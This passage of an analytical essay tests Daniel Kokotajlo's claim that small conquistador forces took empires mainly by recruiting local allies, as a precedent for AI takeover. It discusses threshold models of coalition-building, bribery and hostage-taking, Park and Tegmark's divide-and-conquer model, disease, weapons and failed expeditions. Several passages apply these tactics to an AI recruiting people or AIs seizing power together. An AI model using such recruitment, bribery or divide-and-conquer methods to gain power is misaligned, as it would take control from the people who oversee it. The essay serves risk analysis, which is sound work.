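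Granovetter took the thresholds as given, but the conquistadors worked to change them. The arrest of Moctezuma's tax collectors, for instance, lowered the Totonacs' threshold for joining Cortés. In the invented example, a skilful newcomer would first have to work out that the third city's refusal was keeping the rest from joining. He could then bribe that city, threaten it, or convince it that the coalition was already 30,000 strong.

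Real allies also make mistakes and change their minds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes joined too early, failed to join, or dropped out. In groups of 100 and 1,000 with fairly low average thresholds, these errors made outcomes easier to predict, contrary to what the researchers expected, because a few people who joined by mistake carried the process across gaps between members' thresholds. Occasionally such people started a movement that had no natural instigator. Outcomes in groups of ten remained very unpredictable. After 100 steps, the standard error of the share that had joined was 21 percentage points, compared with 27 when nobody made mistakes.

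A conquest that depends on a few cities or generals resembles the small group. One ally's misjudgement can decide the outcome, so a commander could read the politics well and still fail. An AI that recruited very many people would be closer to the large group, where the outcome depends more on the general level of support and less on the exact order in which people join.

### Did they beat forces ten thousand times larger?

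In the discussion of his talk, Kokotajlo wrote that, judging by a list of the conquistadors' equipment, he would have expected them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size. He said they instead defeated empires "four orders of magnitude" bigger, or about ten thousand times their size.

That ratio is right only if it compares the soldiers who landed with the whole population of the empire. Cortés had 500 men and the empire had five million people, which gives ten thousand to one. Kokotajlo puts the Aztec side in the final assault at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, or between 160 and 600 for each of Cortés's men. But by then allies were fighting alongside the Spaniards, and by his figures the combined force was between a quarter and two and a half times the size of the defending one. At Plassey, too, the real odds were much shorter than the nominal ones.

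The conquerors gained most of their control by recruiting people or keeping them out of the fight. The large ratio of conquered to conquerors therefore measures how far a small group's control spread, not how many local soldiers one European soldier was worth.

Kokotajlo had first thought of the gap between ten and ten thousand as a multiplier, a hidden factor by which the conquistadors were stronger than they looked. The participant who compared conquest with great fortunes thought an epidemic or a gene spreading through a population was a better model, because each conquest can help with the next. Kokotajlo agreed and called his own idea "a non-starter".

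He may have given it up too completely. In the invented example, suppose the newcomers are 500 men, each worth ten local warriors, the advantage Kokotajlo would have guessed from their equipment. They are then worth 5,000, just enough for the first city to revolt. With an advantage of nine they would be worth 4,500, and there would be no revolt. Once the revolt starts, extra strength adds little. Newcomers worth 14,000, almost three times as strong, end up with a coalition only nine per cent larger. Doubling the number of cities, with the same spacing between their thresholds, would almost double the coalition. A multiplier can therefore determine whether the process starts and whether it gets past a gap between thresholds, while the number of potential recruits determines how far it goes.

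This also weakens the argument that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else combined. The newcomers in the example never have more than a fraction of the hegemon's strength. They do need enough to bring in the first ally, though, and that could be a lot, since there may be no potential ally with a low threshold.

### Capturing the ruler and keeping the tax collectors

A newcomer who controls the head of an existing hierarchy may be able to skip much of the slow work of recruiting allies one at a time. People obey a ruler partly because they expect everyone else to, so they may keep obeying for a while after a captor starts dictating the ruler's orders. Pizarro's men travelled safely through a country full of Inca soldiers because Atahualpa, his captive, had told people to let them pass.

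Capturing a ruler lets a small force command his subjects only under narrow conditions. Power must be concentrated enough for the captive's orders to matter, and his subjects must lack an agreed way of replacing him. They must also care whether he lives, or at least fear blame for his death. The method works best where officials owe their positions to the captive personally, as Atahualpa's generals did. The captor's hold weakens as people realise the orders are not really the ruler's own, and killing the hostage ends it.

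Bribery avoids some of these problems. The nawab of Bengal stayed free and kept giving orders, but the generals who should have carried them out had agreed to do nothing. Unlike a captor, a briber doesn't need to reach the ruler in person, but must know which subordinates are dissatisfied and have something credible to offer them.

One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk doubted that conquered territory is worth having, because garrisons are expensive, the conquered may not fight for their conqueror, and a new possession might cost more than it brings in for about a generation. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés's army was 98 per cent Indigenous even during the war, and that soon afterwards the same allies marched with Spaniards against neighbouring peoples. Restall describes one such campaign in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Pedro de Alvarado entered highland Guatemala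 in 1524 with thousands of Nahua allies, expecting to find another rivalry he could use, and found one between two Maya peoples.

Indirect rule made it easier for a few Spaniards to command a large population. As another participant noted, the Spaniards at first did not speak the local languages, so they worked through local nobles and kept the existing systems of tribute and compulsory labour. The doubter replied that this gave them only crude control, because a state that runs as before will spend most of its income as before and may have little left for further conquest. The objection is reasonable in general, but Spain took so much treasure out of the Americas within a generation that prices rose across Europe.

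Each conquest could make the next one easier, but only up to a point; otherwise a single empire should have taken over the world long ago. A participant estimated that large premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. Kokotajlo suggested two reasons for these limits: distance slows communication, and rulers quarrel more among themselves when their enemies are weak and far away. Distance would matter much less to an AI that can send messages around the world instantly, but quarrels might still divide several AI systems that had taken power together.

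### When does it pay to unite?

The hegemon and its subjects could have stopped the newcomers by joining forces. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models why people who share a threat often fail to do this. The two MIT physicists built the model to study the campaign against AI systems that replace human workers, in which current victims get little help from future ones. They apply the same mathematics to wars.

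The defenders consist of *m* parts and the attackers of *n* parts. The parts fight one at a time, along a line of battlefields that each side can lose and win back. If the attackers' total strength is *s* times the defenders', the odds that the defenders win any one battle are *n* to *s* × *m*. Writing *x* for *s* × *m* / *n*, the defenders' chance of winning the whole war is

(1 − *x*^*m*) / (1 − *x*^(*m*+*n*)),

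or *m* / (*m* + *n*) when *x* equals 1.

Suppose a single attacker is half as strong as all the defenders together. By this formula, united defenders win two wars out of three, but if they split into ten parts that fight separately, they win only one in five. If the attacker is only a tenth as strong as the defenders, they win ten wars out of eleven, whether they are united or split into ten. They do better still if they split into five equal parts, because each part is twice as strong as the attacker and one unlucky battle does not lose the war. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best defence only when the threat is strong enough.

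This fits the early stages of the conquests quite well. Five hundred Spaniards on the coast gave the peoples of Mexico little reason to set aside their old wars, and by the time the danger was obvious, the Spaniards had an army of allies. But Park and Tegmark's attackers do not grow by recruiting the people they defeat, and such recruitment is the most important part of Kokotajlo's account. Their model explains why defenders may stay divided, but not how the attackers become strong enough to defeat them, which the threshold model does explain.

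In the second half of the model, each member of the defending side decides whether to accept greater unity. Uniting costs *c* immediately and requires everyone's consent. Victory brings a benefit *b* in every later period, which members discount at a rate *r*. If unity raises the chance of victory by Δ*q*, a member refuses when

(*b* / *c*) × Δ*q* / (*e*^*r* − 1) < 1.

Park and Tegmark derive five reasons why members of a group might refuse to unite against an enemy. Myopic members care too little about the future. Naive members underestimate how much defeat would hurt them compared with helping. Collaborationists expect to gain from the enemy's victory. Defeatists think the enemy is too strong for unity to make a difference, and complacent members think it is too weak for unity to be necessary. Atahualpa was complacent when he left the mountain pass undefended. The lakeside towns that went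 over to Cortés late in the siege may have been defeatist about the Mexica cause.

Tlaxcala and the Mexica were old enemies, so although Tlaxcala fits the label of collaborationist, the label misleadingly suggests that the Tlaxcalans betrayed a common cause. Requiring everyone's consent is also too strict for most wars, since a partial alliance can be enough.

Three historical examples offer preliminary support for the advantage of fighting an enemy piece by piece, at odds of about four to one or less. In 1796 Napoleon, with 38,000 men, separated and beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians. In Operation Compass, a British offensive in North Africa during the Second World War, 36,000 troops defeated 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to help each other. In the First Balkan War, four allied states defeated an Ottoman Empire that had scattered its own armies. None of the victors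 depended on winning over the defeated, so these cases are weak evidence about how the conquistadors gained control.

### Why did nobody divide the Spaniards?

The threshold model may partly explain why no local ruler profited from the Spaniards' own quarrels, a puzzle Kokotajlo raises. A Spaniard unhappy with his captain could join another and still hope for land and titles from the same king. If he joined the Mexica, he would probably have given up both, along with any safe way home. He therefore had a low threshold for changing sides within the Spanish camp and a very high one for leaving it. That is why Cortés could absorb Narváez's army after a single night's fighting.

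A few hundred men surrounded by a hostile population also had an immediate reason to stick together. If they quarrelled for long, they would all die, whereas a city at odds with its neighbours could usually expect to survive. Language made it harder for outsiders to interfere, since the few people who could translate worked for Cortés, though Moctezuma still managed to exchange messages with Narváez.

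In Peru, the conquerors' civil wars gave local leaders much more time to interfere, but the Incas were divided, so their interventions partly cancelled each other out.

Local leaders often succeeded in using the newcomers, a fact also missing from Kokotajlo's question. The Tlaxcalans used Cortés to destroy the Mexica, Manco used Pizarro to defeat Atahualpa's generals, and Bengal's bankers used Clive to remove a nawab they feared. Each got what they wanted from the first war but lost the later struggle over who would rule. The Europeans had an advantage in that struggle because they kept receiving men from overseas and were often the one partner that rival allies had in common.

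### Why did the allies stay?

The Spaniards had to be frightening to be worth having as partners, but anyone that frightening might also turn on their allies. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to take the risk. The Mexica were an enemy they already knew, while a Spanish betrayal was only a possibility. The Spaniards were dangerous in battle but so few that it must have been hard to imagine them governing the country. And once a city had fought openly for the Spaniards, it needed them to win, because the Mexica would punish the city if the Spaniards lost.

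The allies' position became harder after the victory. In the invented example, the ten cities end the war with 100,000 warriors and the newcomers with 5,000, so the cities could expel them by acting together. But the first city to rebel might face the newcomers and the other nine cities, a force of 95,000. Each city would have to be confident that the others would join it, which is the same problem that kept them all under the hegemon. The newcomers could make this worse by treating some cities better than others. The Tlaxcalans, for example, kept a favoured status after the conquest, which gave them something to lose by rebelling.

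Machiavelli thought that allies in this position almost always come to regret it. Venice, hoping to gain two towns in Lombardy, invited Louis XII of France into Italy and so made him master of two-thirds of the country. Machiavelli drew from such cases the rule "that he who is the cause of another becoming powerful is ruined". Yet *The Prince* also describes how Louis lost Milan almost as soon as he had taken it. The people who had opened the gates to him found that he would not give them what they had hoped for, and turned against him while his hold on the city was still weak. The Spaniards were luckier or more careful. Most of their allies learned how much they would lose only after enough settlers and soldiers had arrived to make a revolt very dangerous.

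## Were weapons and disease the real cause?

The alliances may have mattered less than they seem. If Spanish weapons could defeat any army in the Americas, or if smallpox had already destroyed the empires, Cortés and Pizarro might have won without much local help, and their conquests would be poor evidence about persuasion. An older explanation, that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods, would also weaken the precedent, because Cortés's victory would then have depended on a mistake few people would repeat.

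### Horses, steel and guns

On open ground the Spaniards were very hard to beat. Townsend explains in *Burying the White Gods* that their crossbow bolts and shot went through Indigenous warriors' cotton armour, while their own metal armour protected them from most return fire. An archer could shoot six arrows in the time a Spaniard took to fire a gun once, but the arrows did little harm. Three horsemen could turn a desperate fight into a rout. They could also feed the army with surprise raids on villages and markets. The Incas were no better equipped. They fought with slings, clubs, axes and spears tipped with bronze or bone, according to TheCollector's *The Inca Empire*, and their light armour stopped arrows but not steel.

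Some military historians think the gap between Old World and American armies was very large. Bret Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, calls the Old World's conquest of the New "wildly overdetermined". He thinks that steel, horses, ocean-going ships, disciplined close formations or disease alone would probably have given almost any farming society of Europe, Asia or Africa an overwhelming advantage. Guns mattered less. A Roman legion or a Han Chinese army, fifteen centuries earlier, would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. He puts American armies "thousands of years behind" in military technology, though American societies were often not behind in other kinds of technology.

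This contradicts Kokotajlo's premise that the conquistadors' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. When a reader quoted Devereaux to him, Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor but still doubted that it was the whole explanation.

The gap of thousands of years is how long Old World armies had used iron and cavalry, and it overstates the Spaniards' advantage in battle. Devereaux is also explaining why some Old World society was likely to conquer the Americas once it could land an army there, which is easier than explaining how 500 men brought down an empire in two years. The Spaniards lost much of their advantage away from open ground. Townsend counts at least two ambushes in gorges that each killed more than forty of them, and hundreds died on the causeways of Tenochtitlan. In Peru, Spanish columns crossed the mountains safely in 1533, but men in similarly armed columns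 died there in 1536, after the people along the road had changed sides.

### How fast did the defenders adapt?

The Mexica learned to counter the Spaniards over about fourteen months of open war. They made extra-long spears and sometimes brought down a horse and its rider. Their canoe crews learned to zigzag so that gunners could not aim at them, and once lured two Spanish boats into the shallows and captured both. The Mexica also opened a dike to try to trap the Spaniards on an island.

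Using the captured weapons against the Spaniards was harder. The Mexica put lances to use at once. They also apparently made captured crossbowmen shoot at the Spaniards or teach others to, but the bolts went astray. They lacked the powder and training to fire a captured cannon, so they sank it in the lake. Manco's soldiers went further in Peru, where they had three years to study horsemen before they attacked Cuzco. In both countries, the defenders learned quickly, but they had to learn during a war they were already losing.

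### Weapons as a reason to join

Townsend puts technology at the centre of her account, including ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. In her view, technology also kept the allies loyal, because they could see that their villages would not survive Spanish raids and that ships could keep bringing more Spaniards.

The order of events offers some support. After the flight from Tenochtitlan, Cortés sent ships with treasure to buy horses and weapons. Francisco de Aguilar, one of his soldiers, later recalled that other ships arrived and that towns then offered themselves peacefully. The Spaniards burned some towns that had received envoys from Tenochtitlan, and the next day three chiefs came to promise never to receive such envoys again.

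Some historians distrust explanations of this kind. According to Dyck, Covey sees the continued emphasis on Spanish technological and social advantages as an uncomfortable legacy of the nineteenth century, when writers cited such advantages as proof of racial superiority. Townsend answers that a people's technology does not show how intelligent they are. Following Jared Diamond, she attributes the technological gap to the protein-rich wild plants that let some Eurasian peoples take up settled farming much earlier.

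If Townsend is right, weapons were part of what made Cortés persuasive. His promises and threats worked because people had seen what his horsemen could do. A newcomer without a comparable way to help or harm potential allies would have found it much harder to recruit them, however well he talked.

### Smallpox reached Mexico after the first alliances

Smallpox came to Mexico in April or May 1520 with Narváez's fleet. A judge who sailed with the fleet reported in August that Indigenous people from Cuba had infected those on the mainland (McCaa 1994, *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*). Many chronicles instead name an enslaved African as the source. The disease moved slowly inland to Tlaxcala and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October.

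By then Cortés had allied with the Totonacs and with Tlaxcala, entered the capital, lost it and found refuge among the Tlaxcalans. Disease cannot explain how he won his first allies, but it may help explain how he took the capital the following year.

Smallpox killed leaders on both sides. Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, died after eighty days in power. New Mexica rulers usually raided subject towns to establish their authority, but his young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do so. Díaz remembered entering Texcoco unopposed in January 1521, partly because many of its warriors were still recovering. Tlaxcala lost Maxixcatzin, who had argued for staying loyal to Cortés after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan. According to Cortés, so many chiefs were dying that people asked him to choose their successors. He had reason to exaggerate his authority, but the story is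 plausible. Nearly everyone in Spain caught smallpox in childhood, so the Spaniards were mostly immune. Even if the disease killed Tlaxcalans and Mexica at the same rate, it increased the Spaniards' influence within their alliance.

Historians dispute how many people died of smallpox. Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild and no worse than smallpox in Europe. McCaa replied that Brooks had misread his sources and relied on a corrupted text of the Franciscan friar Motolinía's account. Motolinía had written that half the people died in some provinces and slightly fewer in others, but a copyist, probably in Spain, changed this to more than half in most provinces. McCaa concludes that the death rate was well above Europe's but below half.

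More recent estimates fall within that range. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* estimates that a fifth to a third of some 25 million people died within six months. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) also puts the deaths at 5 to 8 million, and attributes another 7 to 17 million to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. Those later epidemics may have been native fevers carried by rodents and made worse by drought. The familiar figure of 90 per cent therefore describes about a century of epidemics, most of it after Tenochtitlan fell.

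Medical writers sometimes overlook these dates. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls smallpox "the pivotal factor" in Cortés's victory and places the outbreak during the siege, but the siege began at least seven months after smallpox reached the city.

### What killed Huayna Capac?

An epidemic struck Peru before Pizarro's invasion, but its cause is uncertain. Many accounts blame smallpox for the death of the emperor Huayna Capac and the collapse of Peru's population. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions both claims. The InterAmerican Institute proposes bartonellosis, a bacterial disease spread by sand flies. It causes fever and a severe rash, and has broken out in armies on the march.

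The first genetic evidence of smallpox in the Inca lands appeared in *Science* on 30 July 2026. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that researchers tested the bones of 13 people from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile and found the virus in two of them. The strain had split from a European line in about 1296, which confirms that smallpox came from Europe. But Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* places the two deaths somewhere between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, so the find does not show whether smallpox arrived before Pizarro.

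The death toll in Peru is even less certain. Khrystyne Tschinkel, a bioarchaeologist who reviewed the paper, told CIDRAP that nobody has found the remains of the millions who supposedly died. Covey pointed to census data from the 1570s that indicate the population had fallen by about half within some thirty years. He blamed forced labour and hunger for part of the decline.

Whatever killed Huayna Capac, his death led to a war of succession between his sons, which gave Pizarro allies. But the empire still functioned, and in 1532 Atahualpa had a large army and full storehouses.

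### Does a state lose power in proportion to its dead?

Matthew Barnett made the most detailed challenge to Kokotajlo in a review of his post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Barnett argued that disease was the main cause of both American conquests. He pointed to Africa, where Europeans made few conquests before the late nineteenth century even though many societies had weapons no better than the Incas'. The difference, he said, was that these societies were immune to Old World diseases. He thought people worried about AI should draw a lesson about engineered pandemics rather than cunning.

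Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque had succeeded without help from disease. He also argued that even a terrible epidemic would leave most of the puzzle unsolved. If disease destroyed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, a force that seemed to have defeated an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have defeated one 1,000 times its size.

Barnett replied that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people is no longer a civilisation, because its chain of command falls apart. Another participant said that Kokotajlo assumed a state's power falls roughly in line with its population, while Barnett assumed that losing 90 per cent of the people destroys at least 99.9 per cent of the power, since the survivors can no longer coordinate. On Barnett's assumption, a state's advantage of 10,000 to one over its invaders shrinks to ten to one or less, so far less of the invaders' success has to be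 explained by cunning.

Barnett gave several reasons to expect such a collapse. A disease that nobody understands may lead people to blame each other, whereas an outside enemy can unite them. Many survivors are blind or weak, and crops go untended. Evidence in McCaa supports the idea that such losses can lead to more deaths. When everyone falls ill at once, as chroniclers described in Mexico, nobody is left to bring food and water. In an epidemic among the Hopi of the American south-west in 1898–99, 421 infected people accepted nursing and 24 of them died, or 6 per cent. A settlement about half that size refused nursing, and 163 people died there, or 74 per cent.

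Both men were arguing about a death toll far higher than Cortés's enemies suffered during the war. If between a fifth and a half of the population died, and power fell in proportion, a ratio of 10,000 to one would drop only to between 8,000 and 5,000 to one. The Mexica were also still able to act, since they replaced their dead emperor and defended a blockaded city for months. Kokotajlo also mentioned the Black Death. He thought it killed a comparable share of Europeans without letting small bands of adventurers seize their governments, though he had not studied the question.

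Barnett was right that Kokotajlo's original post said too little about disease. Barnett accepted that small groups can take over large areas, but not that small advantages are often enough by themselves. In Peru, an epidemic may well have caused the civil war that Pizarro depended on. Kokotajlo replied that civil wars are common and that an outsider can exploit one whatever its cause. Bengal supports this view, because the nawab's bankers and generals turned against him without any epidemic.

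### The story of the white gods

Cortés never claimed in his letters that anyone took him for a god. Francisco López de Gómara, who was his chaplain in Spain and had never seen the Americas, was among the first to print the idea, in 1552. In the best-known version, the god Quetzalcoatl had gone east and promised to return in a certain year, and Cortés happened to arrive that year.

Townsend finds no good evidence that the story existed before the conquest. She cites Susan Gillespie, who studied every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl and found that the full story first appears in the 1560s, when the friar Bernardino de Sahagún edited the Florentine Codex, a long work on the Mexica in Nahuatl and Spanish. In the codex, people also mistake an earlier explorer for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, a year before Cortés arrived, which undermines the coincidence of dates. Quetzalcoatl was also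 not especially prominent in Tenochtitlan.

Sahagún's assistants had a motive to embellish, because they were sons and grandsons of the nobles and priests whom people blamed for failing to foresee the invasion. A tale of prophecies and omens made it seem that their families had foreseen it after all. The omens they listed also closely resemble passages in Greek and Latin books available at their school.

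Nahuatl speakers did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". But the word could also mean a dangerous power or a person who played a god in a ceremony, and the strangers had no known city or rank to be named by. Díaz tells, as a joke, a story in which Cortés sent a lame, one-eyed, badly scarred musketeer to help some allies against their enemies, to strengthen the idea that the Spaniards were *teotl*. The story makes little sense if the word meant only a glorious deity.

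The Mexica did not behave as if they worshipped the Spaniards. Moctezuma had the coast watched from 1517 and sent painters to record the Spaniards' numbers. His warriors killed captured Spaniards with a blow to the back of the head, the way they killed criminals. Indigenous witnesses remembered the Spaniards quarrelling and jabbing fingers in each other's faces when a catapult they had built dropped its stone almost straight down.

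Kokotajlo had already rejected the story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods in his post. His precedent is more worrying without that story, because the Mexica watched the small Spanish force closely, knew the Spaniards were human, and still lost.

### A test against an old history

After his post drew criticism, Kokotajlo read William Prescott's histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Before reading them, he published predictions of what he would conclude, which he later graded himself.

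| Prediction | Confidence | Kokotajlo's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from disease among Cortés's allies and enemies were within a factor of ten | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, possibly over 50% |
| The book has evidence that disease helped Spain keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
| Cortés knew much more than Aztec leaders about earlier encounters between Europeans and Americans | 90% | Probably, but less clearly than expected |
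| The Mexica understood Spanish arms and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Mexica were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Technologies ranked by importance: steel armour, horses, steel weapons, guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| Disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing Inca numbers and starting a civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro's strategy drew on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes, he even interviewed Cortés |
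| The Incas knew nothing of the Aztecs' fate | 50% | Yes |

Publishing the predictions made it harder for Kokotajlo to fit his conclusions to whatever he read. But one reader pointed out that the criteria were loose, and Kokotajlo agreed. The first prediction would hold even if Cortés's enemies had died at nine times the rate of his allies. The verdict on Cortés's chances relies on the claim that he ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, which historians now doubt.

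Another reader objected to the choice of book. Prescott published his histories in 1843 and 1847, long before much of the evidence historians now use was available. Dyck says that in the tradition Prescott founded, brave and resourceful European men drive events and Indigenous people play secondary roles. A reader looking for examples of European cunning in such a book will probably find them. Kokotajlo replied that the newer books recommended to him seemed more tendentious than Prescott's. Kokotajlo's doubts about disease hold up best, because McCaa's dates for the epidemic in Mexico independently support them.

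### Four cases side by side

Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* lists superior technology, local alliances, disease and civil war as things the Spaniards exploited in Peru. Comparing Peru with the other conquests helps show which of these a small force could do without.

| Case | Weapons | Disease | Civil division | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Large advantage in open country, much less on causeways | Smallpox from 1520, after the first alliances | Tlaxcala and discontented subjects against the Mexica; Texcoco's royal family split | Narváez's men, then ten more ships in 1520–21 |
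| Peru, 1532–72 | Large advantage in open country, less in mountains | Epidemic before the invasion, cause disputed | War between Atahualpa and Huáscar; subject peoples against the Incas | Almagro's men in 1533, later settlers and soldiers |
| Portuguese ports, 1507–15 | Strong at sea, similar weapons on land | No new epidemic; disease weakened the Portuguese at Goa | Goa's Hindus against Bijapur; Malacca's merchants against the sultan; Hormuz's king and minister at odds | Ships from Portugal, soldiers and a harbour from Cochin |
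| Bengal, 1756–65 | Similar guns, better-disciplined troops | No new epidemic | Bankers and generals against the nawab | Troops from Madras and a naval squadron |

Every success involved local division, outside support and some military advantage. That advantage was cavalry and steel in the Americas, ships in the Indian Ocean, and disciplined infantry in Bengal. A new epidemic occurred only in the Americas, so small-group conquest does not always require one, although Cortés might have failed without smallpox.

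The other three factors appear together each time, so we cannot tell from four successes how much each contributed, or whether a newcomer could do without one of them. All four groups of outsiders had a force that people had reason to fear or want on their side, so none won by persuasion alone. None took a large inland state by arms alone either. The cases are also not fully independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés. The table leaves out the commander's skill because it is hard to judge separately from the victory it is supposed to explain. Judging it would require knowing how often capable commanders with the same advantages lost.

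## How often did such attempts fail?

Cortés, Pizarro, Albuquerque and Clive are famous because they won. Other commanders with similar weapons and experience, and sometimes more men, failed. If enough adventurers set out, a few may succeed through luck alone.

In his original post, Kokotajlo answered the charge of cherry-picking by denying that the conquistadors had made many attempts and succeeded in only a few. He argued that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He later admitted to a vague worry that the conquistadors had all just been lucky.

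After Kokotajlo's 2020 talk, someone asked him about conquistadors who had failed. He guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. In the written discussion, he recalled reading that invaders had conquered India in 19 of 21 attempts, "or something like that", but gave no source. Many of India's conquerors brought large armies, so even an accurate figure would be weak evidence about how often small groups fail.

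He was right that the Americas held no third empire on the scale of the Aztec and Inca ones. But several expeditions that went looking for one met organised resistance as well as hunger, and in Asia small European forces had plenty of states to attack.

### Looking for another Peru

Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had captured in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528. He marched inland and lost touch with his ships. His men seized a village of the Apalachee people, took its maize and held a chief hostage, according to FCIT, an educational website. The Apalachee fought back. With food short and many men ill, about 240 Spaniards built five crude boats and set out for Mexico. According to CNM's *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*, they expected a short trip, but the current of the Mississippi and a hurricane destroyed three of the boats, including Narváez's. Four of the 300 men sent to settle Florida survived,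 according to The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World*.

Hernando de Soto is a better comparison with Pizarro because he had served under him and led the first horsemen to Atahualpa's camp. The National Park Service's *De Soto National Memorial* puts de Soto's force at some 200 horses and 622 soldiers, nearly four times as many soldiers as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He landed in Florida in May 1539, and his army travelled about 4,000 miles through what is now the south-eastern United States over four years.

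De Soto used Pizarro's method of capturing leaders, which Encyclopedia of Alabama's *European Exploration and Colonial Period* describes as de Soto's standard practice. He held each town's chief until the people supplied food, guides and porters for the journey to the next village. This often worked, but a chief had authority only in his own territory, so de Soto had to capture another chief in the next one. Some chiefs avoided him. When de Soto claimed to be the son of the Sun and summoned the chief of Quigaltam, the chief replied that he did not visit anyone, and that he would believe the claim if de Soto dried up the Mississippi.

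In October 1540, warriors led by the chief Tascalusa fought de Soto's army at Mabila, in present-day Alabama. The Spaniards won, but lost 22 men and much of their equipment. *The Search for Mabila* (2009) calls the battle a decisive blow to Spanish plans for the region. De Soto then refused to meet the supply ships waiting on the coast because he feared his men would desert. He died of fever in 1542. The National Park Service estimates that about 300 survivors escaped down the Mississippi.

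López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain, wrote in 1552 that de Soto had failed because he never settled anywhere, "thinking it would be like Peru". Many of the soldiers had wanted to stay in the rich province of Cofitachequi, so de Soto's judgement was partly to blame. But even a more patient commander would have had no single ruler through whom to control the region. Francisco Vásquez de Coronado also failed further west. According to Lavender's *De Soto, Coronado, Cabrillo*, he set out in 1540 with about 300 soldiers and several hundred Indigenous allies, got as far as Kansas, and went home two years later without finding an empire.

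Francisco de Montejo, who had sailed with Cortés in 1519, left Spain in 1527 with some 400 men to conquer Yucatán. It had a large settled population, but one divided among about sixteen independent Maya provinces. Disease, hunger and Maya attacks wore down his first expedition, and Gonzalo Guerrero, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had become a Maya war leader, refused to join him. Montejo returned in 1531 and won over several provinces, but others besieged his son at Chichén Itzá and drove him out. News of Peru's gold then drew away many of the remaining soldiers, and by 1535 the Spaniards had left. Montejo's son conquered most of the peninsula in a third campaign in the 1540s, with help from the Xiu, a leading Maya dynasty. Another Maya people, the Itza, stayed independent until 1697. The critic who disputed the word "conquest" with Kokotajlo thought fragmentation had made the Maya more resilient.

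Narváez, de Soto and Montejo all had horses, steel and years of experience in the Americas, and they brought the same diseases as Cortés and Pizarro, so these advantages were not enough to ensure success. The experience gap that Kokotajlo describes may help explain why the successful conquerors won, but these three also had that advantage.

### Defeats in Asia

Europeans suffered worse defeats in Asia than Albuquerque's failure at Aden. *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, StrategyPage's review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, notes that before about 1800 Europeans in Africa and Asia mostly held small coastal footholds, and that local peoples often inflicted military disasters on them. The reviewer complains that Sharman never properly explains the great exception, British India.

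In China the Portuguese wanted a fortified trading base rather than an empire. They had made enemies by building a fort without permission near the mouth of the Pearl River, and the exiled sultan of Malacca had asked the Ming court for help against them. In 1521 a Ming fleet blockaded their ships, and only three escaped. Another small Portuguese fleet arrived in 1522 and lost two ships. Ming officials had learned about Portuguese cannon from Chinese men who had worked with the Portuguese. The Ming state was strong and united, and the Portuguese found no faction to support against it. They settled at Macau in the 1550s with Chinese officials' permission.

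The kingdom of Kandy, in the mountains of Ceylon, looked more promising. In 1594 the Portuguese governor, Pedro Lopes de Sousa, marched there with several hundred Portuguese and many thousands of Sinhalese soldiers. He made Dona Catarina, a baptised princess with a strong claim to the throne, queen. Her rival, Vimaladharmasuriya, had lived among the Portuguese and knew how they fought. By the usual account, he let them find a letter suggesting that their main Sinhalese commander was betraying them. The Portuguese killed the commander, and most of his soldiers deserted. Vimaladharmasuriya's forces then destroyed the rest of the army at Danture, and he married the queen. The Portuguese had acted too quickly on the letter, whereas Cortés had questioned the chiefs of Huejotzingo before deciding whether to believe a similar accusation.

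The king of Cambodia asked the Spanish in Manila for soldiers to fight Siam, but by the time about 120 Spaniards sailed in 1596, he had fled and a usurper had taken his place. Two adventurers, the Spaniard Blas Ruiz and the Portuguese Diogo Veloso, arrived before their commander, attacked the palace at night with a few dozen men and killed the usurper. Their commander disapproved and withdrew the expedition. Ruiz and Veloso travelled to Laos, brought back the old king's son and helped him gain the throne. In return, he gave each of them a province to govern. But storms ruined a relief expedition from Manila, and the new king was too weak to protect the two men. In 1599 Malay and Cham soldiers, who had their own influence at court, killed Ruiz, Veloso and nearly all the other Europeans.

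### William Walker in Nicaragua

William Walker took over a country in much the same way as the conquistadors, and lost it within two years. He was an American filibuster, the 1850s term for a member of one of the private armies that invaded countries at peace with their own. Americans organised many such invasions, including attacks on Cuba and on Mexico, where Walker had failed in 1853–54 (May 2006, *Manifest Destiny, William Walker, and U.S. Filibustering to Central America*). None of the filibuster attacks of the 1850s won lasting control of a country.

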